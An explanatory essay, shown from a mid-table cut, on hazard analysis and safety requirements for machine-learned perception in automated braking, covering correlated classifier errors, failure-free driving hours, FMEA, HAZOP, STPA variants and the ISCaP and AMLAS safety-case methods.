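| any one | 0.001% | 1.0% |
| any three | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| three in a row | 12.5% | 12.1% |

All six figures are for a classifier with a 10% miss rate. In the bottom row, concentrating the misses on a few people even helps slightly, because the classifier then misses everyone else less often.

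The car waits for three detections in a row so that it brakes for fewer false ones. At ten frames a second, the classifier processes 36,000 frames an hour. If one frame in 10,000 contains a false detection, a car that brakes on a single frame brakes unnecessarily 3.6 times an hour. If false detections are independent from frame to frame, the probability of three in a row is one in a trillion, which gives about one false activation every 28 million hours.

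Suppose instead that a false detection persists into the next frame with a probability of 0.9, as it might when the cause is a roadside signpost. The classifier still produces 3.6 false frames an hour, but they now come in runs of ten on average, so there are only 0.36 runs an hour. Of these, 81% reach a third frame. The car therefore brakes unnecessarily 0.29 times an hour, or about once every three and a half hours, and the rule prevents only about a fifth of the false activations. It still makes the car fail in an eighth of its encounters with pedestrians. An engineer who assumed independence would have expected the rule to eliminate almost all false braking.

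Confirmation from a different sensor, such as SMIRK's camera check on its radar, can achieve more if the two sensors' errors have different causes.

False braking must also be weighted by the harm it causes. Oboril and colleagues calculated that when two cars are travelling at 130 km/h, one second of hard braking for an object that isn't there causes a severe collision only if the car behind is less than 20 m away. This supports a more lenient rule on false braking for a fairly empty motorway than for dense traffic.

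*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses an aviation system in which the rule is part of the learned component. The system warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. A neural network examines 12 successive images, and the system confirms the sign if the network has detected it in enough of them, in any order. Allowing for two signs per flight, the safety target is about 2 missed signs in 10,000.

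If the network had a 10% chance of missing a sign in each image, independently of the other images, a system requiring six detections would miss about one sign in 20,000, which is within the target. Requiring seven detections would raise that to about one in 2,000, which exceeds the target. But if low sun hid 1% of signs in all 12 images, the system would miss at least one sign in 100, fifty times the target, whatever the threshold. Setting a limit on misses per image from Pai's target therefore also requires evidence of how those misses are related.

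The rules for dropping an object matter as much as the rules for accepting one. The tracker in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) keeps an object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. In the paper's scenario, where a stationary car is ahead, five more misses lead to a crash. If misses were independent and each had a 10% chance, fourteen in a row would happen once in 100 trillion attempts. But a vehicle in Kaul and colleagues' data went unmatched for 16 s, which is a good reason not to believe a figure that assumes independence.

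### How the loop changes its own inputs

In a control loop, the classifier's errors affect which images it receives next, and the calculations so far ignore this. When a car has drifted towards the kerb, its camera views the road from an angle that is rare in recordings of good driving. After the Cruise car hit a woman, its body hid most of her from the lidar, which created an unusual input.

The standard mathematical result on this comes from imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, consider a task of *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). In the situations that the expert gets into, the model chooses a different action from the expert with an average probability of *ε* per step. They prove that

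expected cost of the model ≤ expected cost of the expert + *T*²*ε*

The square comes from two effects. The model has *T* opportunities to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about *ε*. After that mistake, it may be in a situation the expert never encountered, where *ε* does not measure its behaviour. In the worst case, it then incurs the full cost at each of up to *T* remaining steps.

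For ten seconds of driving at ten frames a second, *T* is 100. If *ε* is 0.001 and mistakes had no effect on later inputs, the model would make 0.1 mistakes on average. The bound allows a cost of 10, a hundred times as much. Over 100 seconds, it allows a cost of 1,000 in 1,000 steps, so it no longer limits the cost.

A test set recorded by careful drivers measures something like *ε*, so the result explains how a model can do well on such a set and badly on the road. It does not prove that the model will do badly, because the bound assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake, and many loops do recover. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's simulated car, for example, made up for short interruptions in braking by braking harder afterwards. If a model always recovers within a few steps, the bound grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*².

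The bound also concerns actions, while a classifier produces labels. To apply it to a car, an engineer has to treat the classifier and the decision rule as one model and count a mistake only where a wrong label changes what the car does. Finally, a finite test set can only estimate *ε*, the true error rate over the situations the expert encounters.

A classifier's errors compound when they lead the system into situations where the classifier is less accurate. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways, using a neural network to assign the aircraft's heading to one of three categories. The paper reports that the network was right 96% of the time for one category and 52% for another. If a wrong estimate makes the system turn the aircraft to a heading the network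 classifies less accurately, another wrong estimate becomes more likely.

### What failure-free hours can show

Driving the complete car and counting its accidents avoids these assumptions, because the driving includes the dangerous situations, runs of errors and effects of the control loop. However, this takes many hours of driving.

If accidents happen at a constant rate *R* per hour, the chance of having none in *n* hours is e^(−*Rn*). This falls to 5% when *Rn* is about 3. If a fleet has driven *n* hours without an accident, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Putze and colleagues quote the general form from the ISO annex, which says that showing a rate below *R* with confidence level *α* takes −ln(1 − *α*)/*R* hours without an accident.

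Oboril and colleagues take their human baseline from German motorways, which had 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries in 252.8 billion km of driving in 2019. At an average of 100 km/h, that is about one accident every 130,000 hours. To show that its cars do no worse, a manufacturer needs about 390,000 hours without such an accident, which a thousand cars driving day and night would complete in 16 days.

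Oboril and colleagues' stricter target is one failure in ten million hours, roughly a hundred times better than a human driver. Showing that a system meets it takes about 30 million failure-free hours, or nearly three and a half years for the same thousand cars. If one failure occurs during testing, the total rises to about 47 million hours. Putze and colleagues treat it as well known that mileage alone cannot prove such low rates of harm.

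The ISO annex reduces the testing needed by treating the injury rate as a product of factors, including how often a hazardous behaviour occurs and how often it causes injury. Suppose a hazardous behaviour, such as following too closely, leads to a severe injury once in 1,000 times. To keep severe injuries below one in ten million hours, the behaviour may then occur once in 10,000 hours, and 30,000 hours without it are enough to show this. Testing for injuries directly would take 30 million hours, so the assumed ratio replaces 29,970,000 hours of testing. If the true ratio is 1 in 50, the same test supports an injury rate twenty times higher than intended. Putze and colleagues therefore ask for separate evidence on every factor, collected for the system in question.

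The rule of three also assumes that the test hours resemble the hours the car will drive once deployed. Night driving on empty roads adds to *n* but includes few of the situations in which the car could fail.

A software update undermines the assumption of a constant rate. Suppose a manufacturer plans 30 million hours of driving and changes the model after 15 million. If neither version has had an accident, the 15 million hours on the new one support a claim of no more than one failure in five million hours. The manufacturer can add the old version's hours only with an argument that the new version is at least as safe wherever the old one drove, which retraining does not guarantee.

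Frequent updates limit the evidence that mileage can provide about the current version. A fleet of a thousand cars that drives day and night and receives a new model every month collects about 730,000 hours on each model. Even with no accidents, that supports a claim of one failure in about 240,000 hours, which is about one-fortieth of the ten-million-hour target.

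## How analysts find hazards before deployment

Test driving reveals a hazard only after a car has encountered it, perhaps on a public road. Engineers therefore also analyse the design for hazards while it is still easy to change. They can work up from the components, listing the ways each can go wrong and tracing the effects through the system, or work down from the deaths and injuries they want to prevent, looking for commands that could cause them. Most of the methods are older than learned classifiers, and researchers have adapted several of them.

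### Upwards from component failures

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) produces a table with a row for every way in which a component can fail. For each failure, the analyst records the cause, the effect on the rest of the system and how anyone would notice. Many companies also score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, and multiply the three scores to decide which failures to deal with first. For the braking car, three rows might look like this, with invented scores:

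| Component and failure | Effect on the car | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake line leaks | brakes weakly or not at all | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Dirt covers the camera lens | may miss pedestrians | 9 | 5 | 3 | 135 |
| Classifier misses a pedestrian for six frames | hits her at 14 km/h | 9 | ? | 10 | ? |

The first two rows suit the method. Workshops have records of leaking brake lines, for example, and a pressure sensor can detect a leak. The frequency in the third row depends on which pedestrians step out and in what light, so the analyst has no comparable record. The car cannot detect the miss either. An analyst might not even include the third row, since no part is broken. Molloy and McDermid criticise failure-based methods in general for not examining whether the intended function is safe.

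Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event, such as a missed pedestrian, and breaks it into combinations of component failures. Any one of the failures below an "or" gate is enough to cause the event above it, while an "and" gate requires all of them to occur together. If the failures are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an "and" gate and adds them at an "or" gate when the probabilities are small.

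Suppose that the camera and the radar each independently miss 1% of pedestrians. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the car fails to brake only when both miss the pedestrian. This is an "and" gate, with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. SMIRK brakes only if both sensors find the pedestrian, so it fails to brake when either one misses. This is an "or" gate, with a probability of about 2%. The gates are reversed for ghost braking, so either design makes one hazard less likely and the other more likely.

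The figure of one in 10,000 holds only if the misses are independent. If half of each sensor's misses happen because a parked van hides the pedestrian from both sensors, both miss her in at least 0.5% of encounters, fifty times the calculated figure. Analysts can add the van to the tree as a shared cause, but only if they think of it. A standard fault tree also leaves out time and feedback. Each failure in the tree either has or hasn't happened, so the tree is poorly suited to representing a label that alternates between two categories.

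### Guide words for a pedestrian classifier

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts work from a list of prompts instead of known failures. The method comes from the chemical industry, where engineers used it to study flows through pipes. A team of specialists divides the plant into parts and combines each property of the flow, such as pressure, with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "late". "More" and "pressure" give a deviation from the intended design, and the team works out what could cause it and whether it could do harm. A deviation doesn't have to involve a broken part, so the method can also cover functional insufficiencies.

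Molloy and McDermid adapted HAZOP to perception systems by treating the information that passes from perception to decision-making as the flow. They kept most of the standard guide words but dropped "before" and "after", because they were interested in the contents of the car's list of objects, not the order in which objects joined it. They added "intermittent" for an object that appears in only some images or whose label changes from image to image.

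The team analyses one driving scenario at a time and fills in a table with nine columns, including the deviation, the resulting hazard, the credible causes and any new safety requirements. The illustrative rows below are for the braking car at 50 km/h, with a pedestrian appearing 30 m ahead unless noted otherwise.

| Guide word | Deviation | Effect | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The classifier never reports the pedestrian | The car hits her at 50 km/h | Dark clothing at dusk |
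| Late | It first reports her in the seventh frame | The car hits her at 14 km/h | A parked car hides her legs |
| Other than | It labels her a cyclist | The car predicts that she will ride along the road, and brakes late or not at all | She is pushing a bicycle |
| Intermittent | Her label alternates between pedestrian and cyclist | Depends on what the tracker does when a label changes | She is pushing a bicycle |
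| As well as | It reports a pedestrian on an empty road | The car brakes hard and the car behind may hit it | A life-size figure on an advertisement |
| Early | It reports her from 80 m away | None, because the decision rule waits until the time to collision is short | A high-resolution camera |

The "possible cause" column is where a team would record many of the triggering conditions that ISO's standard on functional insufficiencies covers.

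Most of the effects in the table depend on parts of the car other than the classifier. At 30 km/h, the car could miss the first 23 frames and still stop, so the deviation in the "late" row would be harmless. Molloy and McDermid make the same point about the Tempe crash, which they use to illustrate both "late" and "intermittent". An analyst who studied Uber's classifier without knowing that a new label erased the track could have recorded the right deviation without identifying the hazard.

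The Tempe crash doesn't show that the method would have found the problem in advance, though. Molloy and McDermid chose their guide words partly by looking at reported failures of perception systems, so we should expect the words to fit. Cruise's false side impact is a harder case because a team could have found it with "other than" only if it had thought to analyse the software that located collisions as well as the software that recognised pedestrians.

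The method also produces simple checks that designers might otherwise forget. For a radar that measures the distance to the vehicle ahead, "reverse" gives a negative distance, which is physically impossible, so the software should reject it. Molloy and McDermid recall a medical device that caused two deaths, in part because it did not respond to impossible values.

### Accurate outputs that cause harm

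HAZOP assumes that a problem starts with a deviation from the intended design. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, argue that a learned component can also contribute to a hazard when its output is accurate. They classify hazardous outputs by whether they are accurate and whether the developers expected them from their tests:

| | Accurate | With error |
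|---|---|---|
| Expected | A lane-keeping system precisely locates a lane marking that road workers have removed, and steers by it | Sensor errors make the lane's edge seem farther away than it is, and the car drifts out of its lane |
| Unexpected | A drone turns left to avoid an aircraft, which is often the best choice, but the rules of the air require both to turn right | A classifier that tested well misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

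An FMEA of the lane-keeping system would probably leave out the removed marking, because the classifier finds the marking it was trained to find. The advertisement in the braking example is similar. If the people who labelled the training images counted pictures of people as pedestrians, the classifier is correct by that standard when it reports a pedestrian, and the car brakes for the advertisement.

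Smith and colleagues also distinguish the largest error that the component's requirement allows from the largest error that is safe for the whole system. Suppose the requirement for the braking car's classifier allowed it to miss the first six frames. A model that missed those six frames would meet the requirement, but the car would still hit the pedestrian at 14 km/h.

Whether developers expect an output affects the remedy more than the harm. They can try to prevent outputs they expect, for example by adding training images or penalising those errors during training. For unexpected outputs, they depend more on monitoring and fallbacks during operation. The same missed pedestrian could belong in either category, depending on how thoroughly the developers tested the system. Smith and colleagues say their categories are incomplete. The categories leave out interactions between components, which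 caused much of the trouble in Tempe and San Francisco.

### Causes inside the model and its training

"Dark clothing at dusk" explains a missed pedestrian only partly, because another model might have found her in the same light. Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, follow such causes further back with a method they call HILLS. They apply guide words at three levels: the complete system, the process of developing the model, and the model's internal layers. Their example is an underwater robot that finds a dock with a camera and an object detector. One row from each level, slightly simplified, shows how the analysis proceeds:

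| Level | Deviation | Consequence | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | No action | The robot strays from its path | The camera sends no data | A second guidance system that uses sound |
| Development | Wrong label | The detector is less accurate | A person mislabels training images | Checks on the labels |
| Inside the model | Wrong extraction of features | The detector loses information from the image | An unsuitable setting in a layer that condenses the image | A more suitable type of layer |

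They call problems at the two lower levels "latent hazards", because a mislabelled image cannot injure anyone until a model trained on it controls a machine. They also add guide words for learned components, including "incomplete" for missing data and "perturbed" for data that an attacker has altered.

At the development level, HILLS produces findings that engineers can act on. For the braking car, applying "incomplete" to the training images might lead the team to count the people in dark clothing and find very few. The innermost level is less useful because a recommendation like "choose a more suitable layer" doesn't specify which layer is suitable. Engineers usually find out by retraining and testing the model.

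The links between levels are also weak. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for the same guide word at two levels, so that "no localisation" in the detector might explain "no action" by the robot. They concede that this doesn't work if experts choose different words for the same idea, which they may. As an alternative, they sketch a Bayesian network, which connects causes and effects by probabilities, but the values they use are only illustrative.

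### Downwards from losses: the four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the four-step method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, treats safety as a control problem. Analysts look for commands that would be dangerous, then for reasons the system might issue them.

Analysts first define the losses and hazards. For the braking car described earlier, they would add a second loss (injuries to people in the car and in other vehicles) and a second hazard (braking hard with a vehicle close behind). They then restate each hazard as a safety constraint that rules it out, such as "the car must always be able to stop before it reaches a pedestrian in its path".

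In the second step, analysts draw the control structure. The decision rule is a controller that sends commands to the brakes, and the camera, classifier and tracker provide its feedback. The classifier issues no commands, so analysts consider its errors later, as possible causes of a wrong command. The diagram also includes the driver, who can brake, and the engineers who release new software. For Uber's car, a complete diagram would have shown that Volvo's emergency braking was off and that the operator was the main protection left.

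The third step is to identify unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. There are four kinds, each shown here for the brake command:

| Kind | Example for the braking car |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | No brake command when a pedestrian is in the car's path |
| The controller gives the command | A hard-braking command when the road ahead is clear and another car is close behind |
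| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | A brake command too late for braking to begin within 1.17 s of a pedestrian appearing 30 m ahead |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The command ends while the car is still moving and the pedestrian is still in its path |

The same command can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. A command that ends too soon is easy to overlook when testing a classifier, because the car responded correctly at first. Waymo's cars made this error when they stopped for school buses and then drove on.

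In the fourth step, the analysts look for loss scenarios, which are ways an unsafe control action could happen. For a late brake command, they work back from the decision rule to the list of objects and then to the classifier. In one scenario, a woman pushes a bicycle into the road 30 m ahead. The classifier detects her in every frame, but it labels her "pedestrian" twice, "cyclist" twice, "pedestrian" twice and then "cyclist" three times. The tracker confirms an object only after three identical labels in a row, and it restarts the count whenever the label changes.

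The first run of three identical labels begins in the seventh frame. The car therefore loses six frames, as if the classifier had missed the pedestrian in all of them, and hits her at 14 km/h. The classifier would have scored perfectly on a test that measured only whether it finds people. The tracker also works as designed, and its rule is a sensible defence against ghost braking.

The scenario suggests changing the tracker so that it keeps an object's history and continues counting when the label switches between two kinds of road user. Uber made a similar change after Tempe. Like the York guide words, this example benefits from hindsight. STPA would have led Uber's analysts to ask how the list of objects could be wrong, but they would still have had to think of a changing label.

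### Extending the loop to developers and hospitals

STPA can also cover the people who built the classifier. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) reviewed 31 papers that applied the method to systems with learned components. Only two modelled the development process as well as the system in operation. Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for preparing the data and for training, evaluating and deploying the model. In these loops the developers are controllers, and their decisions are control actions that can be unsafe. DeepSTPA also breaks the model into layers, each passing information to the next.

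One demonstration of the analysis uses an emergency braking system in which the learned component chooses the braking action instead of labelling images. The component learns by trial and error from a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour during training. One unsafe control action is a developer writing a reward function that leaves out a secondary goal. Another, at the level of layers, is a filter that takes in too large an area of the input at once and so extracts too little detail.

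For the changing label in the braking example, an analyst using DeepSTPA would look at how annotators labelled the training images. Perhaps the instructions did not cover people pushing bicycles, so some annotators labelled them as pedestrians and others as cyclists. The unsafe control action would then be issuing incomplete instructions, which a developer can correct. The layers are harder to analyse this way because, as in HILLS, nobody can tell from a filter's size whether the car will brake.

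Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, also included developers and users in their analyses. They applied STPA to three systems: an algorithm that warns doctors of sepsis in preterm infants, a program that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. For each system, they drew three control diagrams, most of which cover stages of development or use. They found that STPA's four steps needed only a few adaptations.

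Many of the unsafe control actions the analysts found were decisions or failures of communication between people. In the sepsis project, for example, the data team might train the model on clinical variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. The model could then score well on past records but give no useful early warning, because it would detect the doctors' suspicion instead of the infection. A recurring cause in all three cases was a lack of feedback between teams, such as when one group trains a model on data another group collected earlier.

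The sepsis case also shows that the control structure can depend on a hospital's rules. An alarm that doctors are free to ignore is feedback for their decision, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm constrains them and therefore belongs above them in the diagram. A false alarm has different consequences under the two rules, even though the model's output is the same.

The three cases show that analysts can apply STPA to very different learned systems. They are weaker evidence that STPA finds the hazards that matter, because Rismani did the analyses herself, then checked them against published research and with experts. The team also says its list of loss scenarios is not exhaustive.

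### Two methods on one mammography robot

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies both a version of HAZOP and STPA to MammoBot, a prototype with two robotic arms that hold a patient in position during a breast X-ray. It is for patients with reduced upper-body strength, whom staff cannot support during the X-ray because of the radiation. The robot estimates the patient's posture from thermal images and adjusts its grip using force sensors in its wrists.

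The team first drew the procedure as a diagram of eight steps, with help from radiographers and a spinal injuries charity. They then applied SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer systems, which has five guide words: "omission", "commission", "early", "late" and "value". At the X-ray step, for example, "early" covers an exposure before the patient is still. With STPA, they looked only at what the radiographer and the patient might do. A radiographer might accept the robot's estimate of the patient's posture before it has settled, and a patient might move away before the arms have released her.

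The analyses led the team to tighten all 19 of its original requirements and to add eight new ones. The published lists credit each change to one method or both:

| | SHARD only | STPA only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original requirements tightened | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| New requirements | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 7 | 7 |

One requirement from STPA is that the robot must show when its posture estimate is provisional, so that the radiographer doesn't approve a movement based on a guess. Another requirement, which came from both methods, is that the X-ray must stay locked until the posture is stable, the arms are still, and both the patient and the radiographer have agreed.

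The totals partly reflect how the team divided the work, leaving technical faults to SHARD and human actions to STPA, so SHARD's higher total doesn't make it the better method. The totals also count requirements, not hazards, and one requirement can address several hazards. Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that either method alone would probably have missed some hazards. This is plausible, but they did not test it by applying each method to the whole system. They worked from a model of the procedure and expert opinion, and the robot has not yet been through clinical trials.

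### How strong the comparisons are

In the DeepSTPA paper, Qi and colleagues compared their extension with ordinary STPA, using an existing STPA of an emergency braking system as the baseline. They rated both methods on six attributes. DeepSTPA was rated "comprehensive" at identifying hazards and causes, and STPA "partial", but they also rated DeepSTPA as slower and more difficult.

The inventors based these ratings on their own judgement and gave no count of the hazards each method found. The comparison's design also almost guaranteed the result. DeepSTPA includes everything in the ordinary control diagram plus the development process and the layers, so it is bound to produce a longer list. The comparison does not show whether the additional entries would prevent any accidents.

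Sun, Li and Zio compared HAZOP, FMEA, STPA and a fourth method by applying them to automatic emergency braking. The HILLS paper cites their work to support the claim that HAZOP is easier to carry out and explain than STPA. A year later, the DeepSTPA paper, which has the same lead author as the HILLS paper, describes STPA as arguably more effective for complex systems. Both claims could be true, and a team with little time might reasonably prefer HAZOP.

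A controlled comparison would give the same design documents to several similarly experienced teams, assign each team a method at random, and count how many hazards each found from a list agreed on by independent experts. Neither the DeepSTPA comparison nor the mammography study did this, and HILLS and the York method come with only worked examples. The choice between methods therefore rests mainly on what each covers. FMEA and fault trees suit hardware with known failure rates, HAZOP suits the output of a perception system, and STPA covers timing, conflicting commands and people. Molloy and McDermid divide the work in a similar way, recommending methods such as STPA for the whole vehicle and their own for perception. They add that STPA has limitations where a driver and a machine share control, although analysts can extend it to address them.

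### Objections and replies

The results depend on the analysts. Two teams may choose different guide words, or only one of them may think of a woman pushing a bicycle. Reusing earlier work can partly address this. Molloy and McDermid point out that aircraft makers keep lists of known hazards for standard equipment and extend them when a design changes. For example, the Airbus A380 has steerable landing gear, which adds the hazard of landing with the wheels at an angle. Molloy and McDermid suggest that car makers could share similar lists for functions such as lane keeping. Such lists would help less with a new classifier's unusual errors, which nobody has yet recorded.

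HAZOP and STPA also produce no probabilities. This doesn't matter for some scenarios, where the remedy is easy to implement and has few drawbacks. For example, a tracker that keeps an object's history when the label changes is probably worth having however often labels change. Probabilities matter when a remedy for one hazard makes another worse. To decide how many detections the tracker should wait for, for instance, engineers need the kind of calculation in the previous section, and they can use the hazard analysis to identify which errors to count.

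Analysts also cannot prove that a list of unsafe control actions is complete. Qi and colleagues, citing the handbook, describe the four kinds of unsafe control action as complete, and it is hard to think of a fifth. But each entry must also specify a context, and the number of possible contexts is unlimited. Analysts of Cruise's car could easily have written "the car moves off when it should stay where it is", but they would also have had to add "with a person trapped underneath", which some of the company's staff might have dismissed as unrealistic.

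The opposite complaint is that the methods find only obvious problems that competent designers would have found anyway. Molloy and McDermid reply that such problems keep appearing in cars on the road, so designers do not always find them. Even when the analysis finds nothing new, it confirms that a component suits its use.

Applying ten guide words to five properties of the classifier's output in 20 driving scenarios gives 1,000 rows, and specialists need to discuss each one. To reduce this work, Molloy and McDermid suggest analysing broader functions and skipping guide words that repeat an earlier result. Under HILLS, a team can stop at the system level if it can deal with every hazard there. These shortcuts save time, but a team that skips a row may miss a hazard it would otherwise have found.

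Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) argue in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that few software teams outside traditional safety-critical industries carry out a hazard analysis, because it takes too long and needs expertise they lack. They propose using language models to reduce the time and expertise needed. As a demonstration, they used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger models, to help with an STPA of a chatbot that recommends hiking trails.

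Hong and colleagues began with 20 groups of people and organisations that a chatbot might affect, and used a model to help identify 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. The analysis of the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The model then merged similar hazards into 50, with a person deciding how finely to divide them. One was the chatbot recommending trails in dangerous conditions, which the researchers say they would not have anticipated without such an analysis. They also used the model to suggest 10 to 15 safeguards for each hazard and to find ways the safeguards could fail, but they rejected or changed some of its suggestions.

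The demonstration shows that a language model can produce a long list of hazards with little effort, but the reduction from 1,159 hazards to 50 suggests that length is a poor measure of quality. Some of the remaining entries, such as the lack of a central dashboard, are missing features that would hardly count as hazards in a braking car. Hong and colleagues present the work as a position paper with an illustration, and they do not measure how many serious hazards the model missed. For a car or a medical device, that number matters more than the length of the list, because a reviewer can delete a useless suggestion but may not notice that a hazard is missing.

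A fair test of whether a model can find hazards would use a system whose developers have recorded its failures but not yet published them. The Tempe crash would be a poor choice because the accident reports have been public for years and are probably in the training data. A model that warned about the classifier's changing labels might only be repeating what investigators had already found.

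## From a system hazard to a requirement on the classifier

A hazard analysis of the braking car produces constraints such as "the car must always be able to stop before it reaches a pedestrian in its path". The engineers who train the classifier cannot test a model against that constraint, because a model on its own has no speed and no brakes. They need a requirement they can measure, such as the share of frames in which the model is allowed to miss a pedestrian 30 m away. They can derive it by running the accident-rate calculation backwards from a rate they are willing to tolerate.

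### From an accident rate to a miss rate

The table does this for the braking car at 50 km/h, with illustrative figures. Each step rests on an assumption.

| Step | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a tolerable rate of pedestrian injuries | 1 in 10 million hours | Regulators and the public accept this rate |
| Allot half of it to missed pedestrians | 1 in 20 million hours | The other half covers every other cause, including those nobody has listed |
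| Divide by exposure: a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead once in 1,000 hours | 1 injury in 20,000 encounters | The car will drive where and how the exposure data suggest |
| Divide by the chance that a failure injures someone, here one half | 1 failure in 10,000 encounters | Failures are no more common in the most dangerous encounters |

The classifier is therefore allowed to fail to find a pedestrian in time in at most one encounter out of 10,000. The number of frames it can miss depends on the pedestrian's distance when she comes into view and on how many detections the car needs before it brakes. The next table gives the highest permitted miss rate per frame, assuming misses are independent and the car must stop with at least a metre to spare.

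| She comes into view at | Frames available to find her | Car brakes on one detection | Car brakes on three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 1 | 0.01% | no classifier is good enough |
| 30 m | 5 | 16% | 0.01% |
| 40 m | 12 | 46% | 5% |

The same accident target can translate into a required miss rate of 46% or of 0.01%. At 20 m, as with the child behind the parked van, even a perfect classifier would not be enough, so engineers have to limit the car's speed.

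The assumption that misses are independent between frames is the least believable one here, so the requirement must also limit the share of pedestrians whom the classifier misses in every frame. Even if the classifier made no other errors, that share could be at most one in 10,000. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 30,000 different pedestrians, with none missed in every frame, to show this with 95% confidence.

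A classifier can also meet a limit on its average error rate while failing much more often for one group. If one pedestrian in 100 wears a dark poncho, the classifier could miss one poncho wearer in 100, detect everyone else, and still meet the limit. Poncho wearers would then face a hundred times the intended risk, which is a reason to set the limit separately for each type of pedestrian. The National Academies recommend a similar approach, in which developers divide the operating conditions into scenarios and require lower error rates where errors do more harm.

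They also describe an accuracy target as a trade-off between the cost of collecting data, the component's error rate and the cost of handling its errors elsewhere. For example, if engineers cannot get the miss rate at 30 m down to 0.01%, they could let the car brake on a single detection, provided they find another way to prevent ghost braking.

### ISCaP: an argument that connects the levels

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found that published safety cases for automated driving left out this calculation. One earlier template gave a limit of 89 crashes per million miles for the vehicle and a success rate of 87% for a traffic-light detector, but did not show how the detector's success rate affected the crash rate. In their own template, ISCaP (Integration Safety Case for Perception), each limit in the argument follows mathematically from the ones below it.

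The analyst first lists scenarios in which a perception error can cause a crash, and works out which pattern of errors would cause it. The crash limit is then a sum over the scenarios:

crash probability ≤ sum of (exposure to the scenario × chance of the error pattern × chance of a crash given both) + remainder

The remainder covers scenarios missing from the list. The analyst then splits the chance of the error pattern by conditions that affect perception but not the car's motion, such as lighting. Finally, the analyst connects the pattern to an error rate per frame, which testers can measure.

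The worked example is the earlier stopped-car scenario, in which the tracker drops a vehicle after nine misses in a row and five more lead to a crash. The approaching car uses a lidar detector and drives at up to 40 km/h, and an approach lasts up to 55 frames. Salay and colleagues treat any 14 misses during an approach as dangerous, consecutive or not.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
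| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Share in which the detector missed the vehicle ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on that share, with 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames, at the upper limit | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 485 |

Weighting the two kinds of scene by how common they are gives about one dangerous approach in 10,000. Salay and colleagues assume that intersections are 500 m apart and that each has a stopped vehicle, and they count every dangerous approach as a crash. They calculate a crash probability of 2.2 in 10 million.

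This figure is a probability per frame, and the car processes ten frames a second. At 40 km/h the car passes 80 intersections an hour, so the figure amounts to one crash every 125 hours. That rate is an upper limit based on pessimistic assumptions, and the real rate could be far lower, but the limit is too high to justify putting the car on the road.

Almost nine-tenths of the calculated risk comes from crowded scenes, although the detector missed slightly fewer vehicles in them. The upper limit on the miss rate is high because there were only 67 crowded test frames. If 1,479 crowded frames gave the same 4.5% miss rate, the total risk would fall by almost nine-tenths without any change to the detector. The developers can therefore use the calculation to decide which data to collect next, which they could not do with an overall accuracy score.

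The calculation also assumes that misses are independent from frame to frame. Salay and colleagues concede that this assumption fails for unusual vehicles, because a detector that misses such a vehicle in one frame will probably miss it in every later frame. If one stopped vehicle in 1,000 were of this kind, the chance of a dangerous approach would be about eleven times the calculated figure.

For the remainder, they suggest starting from a US catalogue of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles. But the catalogue describes human drivers' crashes and is a poor guide to failures like the dragging in San Francisco.

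### AMLAS and the SMIRK safety case

ISCaP does not specify how developers should show that a model meets its limits. The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) addresses this in six stages that produce 34 pieces of evidence. Borg and colleagues followed it for SMIRK, the simulated braking system, and published the results in full.

| AMLAS stage | What SMIRK's developers did |
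|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Assigned both hazards, missed pedestrians and ghost braking, to the pedestrian recognition component |
| 2. Safety requirements | Set numerical limits on its errors |
| 3. Data | Generated images of eight human figures in 4,928 simulated scenes, with different figures for training, internal testing and final verification |
| 4. Learning | Trained the model and checked it on the internal test images |
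| 5. Verification | Gave the verification images to engineers who had not helped to develop the model |
| 6. Deployment | Installed the model in the complete system and simulated whole approaches |

SMIRK's operational design domain, the set of conditions it is meant for, is deliberately small. It is limited to a rural road in clear daylight, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

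The recognition component contains two models, one that finds pedestrians and an anomaly detector that rejects objects that look unlike the training images. The table shows the main requirements and the results on the verification images.

| Requirement | Pedestrian model alone | With the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the pedestrian in at least 93% of images, within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
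| Misses at most 7%, within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
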